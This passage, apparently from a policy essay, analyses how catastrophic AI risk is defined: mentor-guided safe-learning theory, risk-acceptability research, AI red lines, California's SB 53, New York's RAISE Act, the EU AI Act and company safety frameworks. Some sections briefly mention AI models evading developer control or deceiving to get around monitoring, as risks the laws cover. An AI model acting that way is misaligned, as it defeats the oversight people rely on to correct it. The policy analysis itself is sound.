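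The shortfall, or regret, compares the agent with its mentor:

regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round) − (agent's chance).

The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also approach zero. The agent never learns how risky its actions were. For example, after a successful surgery, nobody can tell from the result whether the chance of killing the patient was one in ten or one in a million.

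Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can meet both requirements. In their proof, they represent every possible situation as a point on a line and divide the line into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next.

Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent may ask for help 1,000 times. It can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections, so it has to guess in the rest and is wrong about 450,000 times. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor, who always knows the safe action, is certain to avoid it. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often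 is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run.

The prospects improve if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Formally, the set of rules the mentor might be following must have limited complexity, measured by its VC dimension or Littlestone dimension. The same measures determine whether ordinary learning is possible when no mistake is catastrophic. With VC dimension, new situations must also not be concentrated too heavily on a few cases.

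The agent also has to be able to carry lessons over from one situation to a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this "local generalization" and write it as

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′),

where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x and L is a constant. In words, what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe here as what the mentor would do here. This assumption is not enough by itself, because the impossibility result holds even when it is true.

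When both assumptions hold, the agent can use a simple algorithm. It mostly follows a standard learning method, but asks the mentor for help when the current situation is too different from every one in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations keeps each mistake small. As a result, the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

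This guarantee is only as good as the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless surgeon will end up about as dangerous as that surgeon. Plaut and colleagues want high-stakes systems to have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such person exists. A hospital could adopt that rule without using any of the mathematics.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

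An agent that avoids catastrophe may still do nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the work to agents that must also earn a high reward, where some actions permanently rule out others. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without outside help cannot tell which is which.

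Some earlier research avoided this difficulty by judging an agent only on how well it does from its current position. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows a separate path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent does not, the agent's regret grows with every round.

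Under assumptions much like the earlier ones, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It depends on measuring perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains a major open problem. Requests for help may also fall off very slowly when situations are complicated. If it takes ten numbers to describe each situation, the formula allows for roughly 530,000 requests in a million rounds, before counting constant factors. A mentor who is asked for help in about half of all rounds might prefer to do the work alone.

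The product of chances also ignores anything that happens after the first catastrophe. That is right for human extinction, but a hospital that has lost one patient still has others to protect. Both papers prove similar results for the sum of chances, and the 2025 paper describes that version as minimizing total irreversible damage. This seems the better goal for most local thresholds.

### Why people accept more risk from some activities

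The models do not determine how much risk a hospital or a car company should accept. Older research on technological risk deals with that question, and it began by looking at the risks society already accepts. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Starr studied accidental deaths from technologies in public use. Starr argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances between benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, so past accident figures could be used to infer those balances. By Starr's count, conventional electric power caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and that figure could serve as a standard for judging nuclear power.

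The method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but they may not know about those risks or may have no say in them. Starr recognized part of this problem and warned that authorities or dogma can influence how the public accepts risks it has not chosen.

For *How safe is safe enough* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organization, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to state what level of risk would be acceptable. Participants generally considered existing risks too high, and the risks they perceived had little systematic relationship to the benefits, which counts against Starr's assumption. Once the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels that participants would accept, however, riskier activities tended to be more beneficial. The sample does not represent the public, but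 the result supports the common-sense view that people will accept more danger for a greater benefit.

The study also covered nine characteristics of risks, such as whether they are voluntary and controllable. These reduced to two underlying dimensions, which helped to predict how participants traded acceptable risk against benefit. Starr had proposed that people demand stricter standards for risks they have not chosen. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary of a 1980 paper by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, later research suggested that this accepted view might need revision.

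These considerations can differ between people affected by the same activity. A passenger in a self-driving taxi has chosen to ride and benefits from the journey, but cannot take the wheel. A pedestrian on the same street has neither agreed to the journey nor benefits from it. A car company could reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk for its passengers than for people outside the car, such as the pedestrian in Christiano's example. A surgical patient has agreed to the operation and stands to gain from it, so a risk that would be outrageous in a taxi may be acceptable in surgery. It is less clear whether the patient has also agreed to rely on the software.

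Public attitudes are not always a good guide to policy. Car crashes kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. *Risk within reason*, an article on how society manages threats to life and health, argues that we overreact to some risks, such as trace amounts of carcinogens, and virtually ignore others, such as cars and diet.

If every activity has its own threshold, these inconsistencies may end up in the rules. I still don't think every activity should have the same limit. There are moral reasons to set different limits depending on whether the victims agreed to the risk and whether they share in the benefit, but not depending on the amount of news coverage. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power publish numerical limits, which at least lets outsiders see the differences and demand a justification.

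### Red lines: thresholds without a number

A red line bans a use or behavior of AI outright, without any calculation of acceptable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks as intolerable in themselves instead of managing them. The EU's AI Act similarly bans certain systems under its category of "unacceptable risk".

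The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable boundaries of this kind. The Future Society, a nonprofit that helped launch it, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London that December to discuss what the boundaries should be. Its report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists seven areas in which participants proposed red lines, though not every proposal had full consensus. The proposals would bar AI systems from deciding criminal punishments, encouraging self-harm, helping anyone make a biological weapon, launching a nuclear weapon or acting on critical infrastructure without human intervention.

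Many of these red lines work as local thresholds. Each applies to a particular activity, and someone can cross it without causing any particular number of deaths. A court would cross one by letting software sentence a single defendant. But the reasons behind the campaign are often global. The Future Society describes the targets as large-scale, irreversible harms to society, and the participants' proposed ban on AI systems that update themselves in real time is meant to stop AI from escaping human control.

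The main advantage of this option is its narrow trigger. Before a blackout occurs, inspectors can check whether a power company lets an AI system operate its switches. This avoids much of the difficulty that Shah raised, because the rule applies to conduct rather than outcomes.

However, a definition without a number still has to draw a line. The participants wanted to ban systems with "superhuman persuasion", but they also reported disputes over how much manipulation counts as material. On self-improvement, they noted that companies already use AI to train and improve other AI in a continuous process, so any limit will look arbitrary. A requirement that a human approve each military strike becomes unclear if the human approves everything the machine suggests. Jackson and colleagues make the same criticism of company policies that refer to "meaningful uplift" in creating biological weapons,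 a phrase that identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

Red lines on what people do with AI are also much easier to keep than red lines on how an AI system behaves. A court can decide never to let software pass sentence and keep to that decision perfectly. A developer cannot be sure that its chatbot will never encourage self-harm, because the chatbot answers a vast number of questions and some users will find ways around its safeguards. The participants acknowledged that no guardrail can stop every such attempt. If a single failure counts as a violation, every widely used chatbot will probably violate the ban sooner or later. Regulators would then have to withdraw them all or tolerate some failures. If they tolerated some, they would be applying a numerical threshold without admitting it.

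A combined approach may be more realistic. Touzet and co-authors, whose work Jackson and colleagues review, propose deterministic guarantees against categorically unacceptable events and probability estimates for other risks. This would reserve absolute bans for what an operator can guarantee to avoid, such as connecting a system to nuclear launch controls.

### Does the word "catastrophe" lose its meaning?

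Plaut and colleagues put a discriminatory prison sentence in the same category as bioterrorism. People who work on preventing human extinction may fear that this weakens the word "catastrophic", because a warning about catastrophic AI risk could then refer to anything from a car crash to the end of civilization.

Hospitals have long called the death of one patient "catastrophic", and the context makes clear that they don't mean a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. Debates about AI often lack that context, because the same companies make software for hospitals and publish policies on mass-casualty weapons. Drafters can fix this in one sentence, either by stating the threshold whenever they use the word or by using a different term for local cases, such as "intolerable harm".

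A more serious dilution happens when people apply the local definition too freely. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on Christiano's model, warns that we can't label every bad outcome a catastrophe. If a scratched bumper counted, any car that was driven would eventually cause a catastrophe, and the safest policy would be not to drive at all.

A later post by Christiano, *Low-stakes alignment*, offers a way to separate the cases. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes when a handful of bad decisions would do little damage, so that only the system's average behavior over a long period matters. A translation app that garbles a restaurant menu is low-stakes because its developers can collect the errors and retrain it. Dosing a dangerous drug is not, because a single wrong dose could do serious harm. This test does not catch everything. Christiano warns that a situation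 can deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces, none of which matters much by itself, and admits that researchers still did not quite know how to formulate catastrophes.

### Who sets the limit, and for whom?

An operator that sets its own threshold is tempted to choose one it will never cross. A car company, for example, could define a catastrophe as hitting a pedestrian at 65 miles per hour and leave out hitting one at 40. The usual reason for letting operators decide is that they know their own work best, as surgeons understand surgical risks better than legislators do. But outsiders who lack that knowledge will also find it harder to recognize a self-serving threshold.

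AI companies also set their own thresholds for the most severe risks under the Seoul commitments, so the problem isn't limited to local thresholds. In either case, the best remedy is to have someone else set the threshold, or at least judge whether it has been crossed. Participants at the London meeting discussed a system in which governments would set acceptable risk levels and licensed independent certifiers would check that companies met them. Companies that failed could lose their operating licenses. This would help, although companies can lobby governments, and certifiers may go easy on the companies they depend on for business. The participants worried about loopholes and regulatory capture.

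Handing the decision to the people at risk could lead to excessive precautions. According to *Risk within reason*, this is likely when those people do not share the burden of reducing the risk. Pedestrians might demand that self-driving cars travel at walking pace, since they would be safer and only the passengers would lose time.

This does not justify ignoring the pedestrians. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld interprets the principle that safety matters more than money to mean that when people impose risks on others without their consent, the potential victims' safety deserves more weight than the ordinary economic interests of those who create the risk. He also argues that some cost-benefit rules undercompensate victims for risks of death that they did not agree to. On this view, a car company cannot justify a danger to pedestrians merely by showing that its profits exceed the expected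 cost of the injuries.

Nobody can ask every pedestrian in a city for consent, but a city council can hold hearings before it licenses a fleet, and it can set a stricter limit for people outside the cars than for the passengers who chose to ride. The London participants proposed another protection, a right to challenge any decision by AI that materially affects a person's life. This right works for a welfare claimant but doesn't help someone who has been hit by a car, so the limit has to be right beforehand.

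### Policing thousands of limits

A country that set a separate limit for every use of AI would have to enforce thousands of them. Most countries already do something like this for other technologies. One agency licenses medical devices, another investigates air crashes, and neither needs to understand the other's work. Participants at the London meeting favored building on these arrangements by writing red lines into procurement rules, financing agreements and sector regulations. They considered this more practical than waiting for a global treaty, which governments would probably resist while they compete over AI.

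The approach works best for software with a single purpose, such as a surgical navigation system, which an agency already oversees. A general-purpose model may help both doctors and bank clerks, and its developer cannot know every limit that applies to every customer. The hospital and the bank could each be responsible for their own use, but neither can inspect how the model works or retrain it when it fails. Some uses also have no established regulator. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is not a patient, for example, and there may be no hospital, school or agency whose threshold applies.

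## Fixing the numbers in law

A general-purpose model has no single regulator, but a legislature can still write one definition of catastrophe for every company that builds such models. California did so in September 2025, and New York adopted the same definition in March 2026. Both laws set thresholds in casualties and dollars. The European Union's AI Act instead uses the concept of systemic risk, which it defines without either kind of threshold.

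California's law, SB 53, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Any company that trains one must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state about certain accidents. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk". It faces a penalty of up to $1 million each time it fails to follow that framework. The definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what the company has to study and disclose, because the law doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that poses such a risk.

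### The definition in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm above a set threshold. The law doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material" and gives no probability, so it has no numerical threshold for risk. If a company estimated the chance of a qualifying disaster at one in 10,000 a year, lawyers could disagree about whether that risk was material.

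The company's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only or even the main cause, since a terrorist who releases a pathogen also causes the deaths. Storage matters because thieves could copy a model from a badly protected server. "Materially contribute" is probably stricter than the EU's "directly or indirectly" test for serious incidents, because an indirect cause can be trivial.

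The incident must also either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage property worth over $1 billion. Deaths and injuries appear to count together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. Property can be intangible, but a later section of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroyed $300 million of a bank's property and reduced its market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million would count.

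All of the harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

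The definition excludes some risks regardless of the scale of harm. One exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military strike planned with a frontier model falls outside the definition. Another covers harm from a model combined with other software, unless the model materially contributed to the harm, which the definition already requires.

SB 53 also excludes information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. This makes the law partly a test of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a baseline. California's baseline is a world with libraries and search engines but no foundation models. A company therefore can't excuse its model for explaining how to grow a dangerous virus on the grounds that a rival's chatbot explains it too.

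### Numbers and conduct together

An event has to satisfy both the numerical part of the definition and the list of conduct. Written as a formula, it counts only if

The legal definition covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which an AI helps with weapons, carries out an attack or crime without supervision, or evades control.

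In California, a danger counts as a "catastrophic risk" only if it involves conduct on the law's list and meets the law's threshold for harm. If a frontier model gave hospitals the wrong dose for a common drug and 200 patients died on the same day, the death toll would be four times the law's figure, but the case would be excluded because dosing errors are not on the list. Helping someone make a nerve agent is on the list, but a case in which the agent killed 12 people would be excluded because the toll is too low.

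Summaries often lose one half of the test. The synopsis in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of the bill, describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It omits serious injuries and the required conduct, though the body of the analysis gives the full definition. *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, makes the opposite mistake about New York's original bill. It lists weapons and acts without meaningful human intervention alongside the casualty figure, as if each were enough by itself to count as a "critical harm".

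The drafting is partly to blame. The phrase "arising from a single incident" comes right after the property damage, so a lawyer could argue that it limits only the property damage. More than 50 deaths would then count no matter what the model did or how many years the deaths took. But the list of conduct depends on the same phrase, so under this reading the list would not apply to any case that involves deaths. The reading also fits badly with the findings at the start of the law, where the legislature names hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its concerns.

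Even on the better reading, the list can leave out an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs a frontier model through every step. The criminal is supervising the model, so the attack does not qualify as conduct with no meaningful human oversight. Unless the model evades someone's control, the attack would fall outside the definition even if it caused $5 billion in damage.

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for reporting accidents. A company must notify the state within 15 days if one person is injured because it lost control of a model, or because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company does not have to report other deaths. If a chatbot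 encouraged a user's suicide, for example, the company would probably not have to report it, because it had not lost control of the model in the usual sense.

### How the figures moved

California's legislature first tried to define AI catastrophes in SB 1047. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. These harms included mass casualties from weapons and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks.

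The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that passed in August 2024 kept the $500 million figure but did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties". It covered both single cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and series of them. It also covered precise instructions for an attack, so an attack could count even if a human carried it out. Other grave harms "of comparable severity" were included too. The definition had more force than SB 53's because the bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

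Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the part of his veto message that the Assembly committee quotes, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but rejected a solution without an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. The quoted passage does not discuss the figures.

The next bill was SB 53. The same committee's earlier *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a July hearing, describes a draft that set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the draft also covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. By September, the bill had lowered the casualty figure to 50, dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", and limited its coverage of cyberattacks to unsupervised ones.

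Halving the casualty figure broadened the definition, while the other two amendments narrowed it. The committee's September analysis lists 13 ways the bill had become narrower, including a lower maximum penalty and a higher revenue threshold. On the definition of catastrophic risk, it mentions only that various definitions had been narrowed and refined and that the list of dangerous capabilities had moved into that definition.

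New York initially used its own wording. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage. As in California, the harm had to result from listed conduct, in this case chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The bill had no single-incident clause. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

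Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with nearly verbatim text from SB 53, and legislators negotiated a few stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The replacement, the New York State Legislature's *S. 8828*, repeats California's definition, including the single-incident requirement. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk the same way, though New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days.

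| Text | People | Money | One incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No |
| SB 53 as enacted in September 2025 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
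| RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |

Legislators in the two states do not appear to have explained publicly why they chose 50, 100 or $1 billion. New York probably got its present figures simply by adopting California's text. The two limits in SB 53 are not obviously related to each other. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured, whereas the July draft implied $10 million. There is no sign that anyone intended to double that ratio.

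The figures may also stay in place for a long time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation, but SB 53 has no such adjustment, so rising prices will gradually lower the real value of its $1 billion limit.

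### What the single-incident clause leaves out

SB 53 does not define an "incident". Suppose an unsupervised AI agent tricks 200,000 people out of $10,000 each over a year. Theft by false pretense is on the list of conduct, and the losses come to $2 billion. But if each theft is a separate incident, none comes near the threshold. The July draft would have covered the fraud as a single scheme. Under the enacted law, California's attorney general would have to persuade a court that a year of thefts was one incident.

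Deaths raise the same problem. If an agent broke into the computers of 40 hospitals in a week and two patients died at each, a court could count one attack with 80 deaths or 40 attacks with two deaths each. An engineered pandemic is easier to classify because every death results from one release of the pathogen, even if the deaths continue for years. Harm that builds up without an identifiable event, such as a slow loss of trust in a country's banks, falls outside the definition.

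Nobody in either legislature appears to have argued for the clause in public, but there is a reasonable case for it. After a single incident, investigators have one chain of events to reconstruct. If 60 people died separately in 60 towns, investigators would have to reconstruct 60 chains and show that the model materially contributed to each death, which they often could not do. If fatal overdoses among a chatbot's users rose from 100 to 160 in a year, researchers might suspect that the chatbot caused about 60 of them, but they could not tell which 60, and a more potent street drug might explain the whole increase.

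Companies also need to know in advance what the law covers. A casualty count with no time limit can only rise, and a model with a billion users would pass 50 casualties if it contributed to the serious injury of one user in 10 million. The list of conduct would exclude many of these cases, but small thefts and extortions could still add up until almost any popular AI agent crossed the $1 billion threshold.

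These arguments suit a law that makes companies pay for past harm better than they suit SB 53, which requires companies to assess future risks. A company can estimate a year's losses from fraud without proving who caused each theft, and the cybercrime estimates that Anterola and colleagues describe already cover a whole year. It is still difficult to prove who caused a harm when a company has to decide whether an accident is reportable. The July wording would have dealt with much of this difficulty, since a scheme normally has a common plan that links its victims. Another option is to add up harms with a common cause over a fixed period, such as 12 months, which would stop the count from rising indefinitely.

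### Systemic risk in the EU

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is one with a significant impact on the Union market that can spread through products built on a model. The year of small thefts that SB 53 might miss could therefore qualify in the EU, and so could the dosing error if many hospitals used software built on the same model. However, the Act sets no number of deaths or amount of money for a "significant" impact.

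It also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in California and New York. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider several ways to read the requirement. They conclude, reluctantly, that a risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others, which would exclude a serious danger that old and new models pose equally.

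On this reading, the AI Act compares the most advanced models with less advanced ones, while California's SB 53 compares a model with sources other than foundation models. Hacker and colleagues object that under the AI Act's approach, an older model can lose its systemic-risk status when better models appear, even though people use it in the same way and it is still as dangerous. They argue that a legislature may have good practical reasons to regulate only the largest models, but that it should state those reasons separately and not build them into the meaning of risk.

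The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 gives companies more detail. A company that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the Act. The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match the subjects of California's list. The Code describes kinds of risk and what makes them worse, such as speed and difficulty of reversal, but it does not specify how much harm is required.

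During the negotiations, people disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal attention to fundamental rights. The compromise favors the extreme dangers. Large-scale discrimination is not among the four systemic risks that the Code specifies, but companies must still consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues also criticize the market test. Software that discriminated against a minority across Europe would violate people's dignity, but its effect on the market might be indirect or hard to measure. The same could be true of false information that damages democratic debate. The Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonize its internal market, may explain the test. But the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, has the same basis and defines systemic risk without a market test.

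Hacker and colleagues propose reading "Union market" broadly, as a market established by law that includes fundamental rights. The EU AI Act partly supports this reading, because it lists harm to those rights as a possible cause of a market impact. But as they acknowledge, the wording still seems to require the impact as well as the harm. If every serious violation of rights counted as a market impact, that requirement would add almost nothing. Amending the Act would be a cleaner solution.

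The market test matters less for sudden disasters within the EU. An attack that killed thousands of Europeans or shut down a country's electricity would clearly disrupt trade as well. The test is an obstacle mainly for widespread harms that have no obvious price.

### The White House accord and later bills

The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

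The accord calls for companies to monitor their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies must also ensure their models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. None of these accounts mentions a definition of catastrophic risk, a death toll or a financial limit. An executive order issued the same day called for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, but defining the technology would not establish how much harm counts as catastrophic.

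Later bills in the New York State Legislature build on the state's definition. One would require minimum standards for company frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Another, on outside verifiers, would have regulators update their rules as the scientific understanding of catastrophic risk changes. If the first bill passes, the definition will help determine what companies have to do as well as what they have to disclose, so the threshold of 50 people will matter more.

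### Between local and global

The American laws' severity thresholds are proportionally much closer to a hospital's than to a global one. Their threshold of 51 deaths is 51 times a hospital's threshold of a single death, but the global threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times theirs. Bostrom and Cirkovic would not call even a $10 billion disaster a global catastrophe, and SB 53's damage threshold is $1 billion.

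These thresholds are not local either, because they apply to a type of product wherever people use it, and no hospital or town chose them to suit its own work. Neither state requires the victims to be its residents. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while Morrison Foerster points out that SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California. A cyberattack that began in Texas and killed 60 people in Brazil could meet either definition.

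The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no death threshold, but its market test makes it regional. An AI-assisted attack that killed 5,000 people on another continent without affecting European trade might fall outside the definition, even though the toll would be about a hundred times the American threshold.

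## Turning a harm threshold into tests for a model

A company can't safely wait until after release to learn whether a new model will kill 50 people, so the largest AI developers test each new model for capabilities that might contribute to such a harm. Each developer describes how severe a harm must be to fall under its safety policy, chooses a few areas in which a model might contribute to a harm that severe, and sets a capability threshold in each area.

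A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the harm threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model might contribute to harm on that scale: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

An area must meet five criteria to join this list. OpenAI must be able to describe a plausible path to harm and measure the capability involved. The harm must be severe by the footnote's standard. It must also be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

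That last criterion works much like the single-incident clause in American law. A model that slowly wore down trust in a country's elections might do enormous damage, but the criterion would exclude that damage if people could still repair it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company now addresses persuasion through other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

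### From thousands of deaths to a laboratory question

The chain for biological weapons starts with a scenario in which terrorists release a known pathogen. If a model could supply the skills that most such groups lack, attacks would become more likely and frequent. OpenAI therefore sets its "High" capability threshold at the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. The help has to go beyond what the novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeated a textbook would not reach the threshold.

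OpenAI then needs tests to run on every major model. These cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Some check whether the model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, and others whether it can order materials online by itself. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, because a determined attacker might do the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

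Before testing, OpenAI chooses scores that would suggest a model may have reached the threshold. A high score is not conclusive, so the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, weighs it with other evidence and can ask for slower and more expensive studies, such as experiments in a real laboratory.

If the group decides the model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must protect the model's weights from theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. The company might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users do, or allow only people it trusts to use the model. Staff measure how well the safeguards work and report the remaining risk. The group can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

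The chain is detailed in the middle and vague at both ends. A novice who succeeded in making a pathogen might kill nobody or a million people, depending on the pathogen, how it spread and how quickly doctors recognized it. The framework doesn't estimate how often such an attack would kill thousands. At the other end, it attaches no probability to "sufficiently minimize", so two committees could read the same report on safeguards and reach opposite decisions.

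OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical", for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen, or that could do all the engineering for a biological threat without a human. The company associates this level with millions of deaths. Its policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### How the companies describe the harm

Anthropic's wording has changed the most. The first version of its safety policy, in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The company has revised the policy eight times since. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, generally uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic handles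 legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents to keep the policy focused on the dangers it considers most important.

A strict reading of the new definition would leave out some dangers that the policy covers. One of Anthropic's capability thresholds concerns models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical weapon. Such an attack could be horrific, but it seems unlikely to threaten human existence or destabilize the world. Another threshold, for novel weapons, refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. That pandemic arguably destabilized global systems, though it killed far less than a tenth of humanity. The words "generally" and "such as" leave room for both thresholds, but they also make it hard to tell which harms the definition excludes.

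Google DeepMind expresses the scale of harm in words, whereas OpenAI uses figures. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes version 3.1 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on 17 April 2026. The framework's main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". None of the thresholds that Rijo quotes gives a number for "severe".

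Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier for "significant but not severe" harm, with proportionate precautions. Without it, a model that could help someone cause harm at that level might not trigger anything in the framework. By contrast, OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, which had played no practical part in its work.

OpenAI now has two definitions of catastrophe. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI says its older framework may define catastrophe differently because it sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, which can go beyond its legal duties.

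OpenAI's 50-death figure leaves out serious injuries, which California's SB 53 also counts. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 could qualify under the law without reaching OpenAI's figure. The omission may only be loose wording, since OpenAI also says that the document covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them.

| Document | Date | Harm that counts | Baseline for judging a model's help with weapons |
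|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first policy | September 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Existential threats or destabilized global systems | The best AI models of 2023 (for novel weapons) |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools available in 2021 |
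| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, from one incident | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | "Severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

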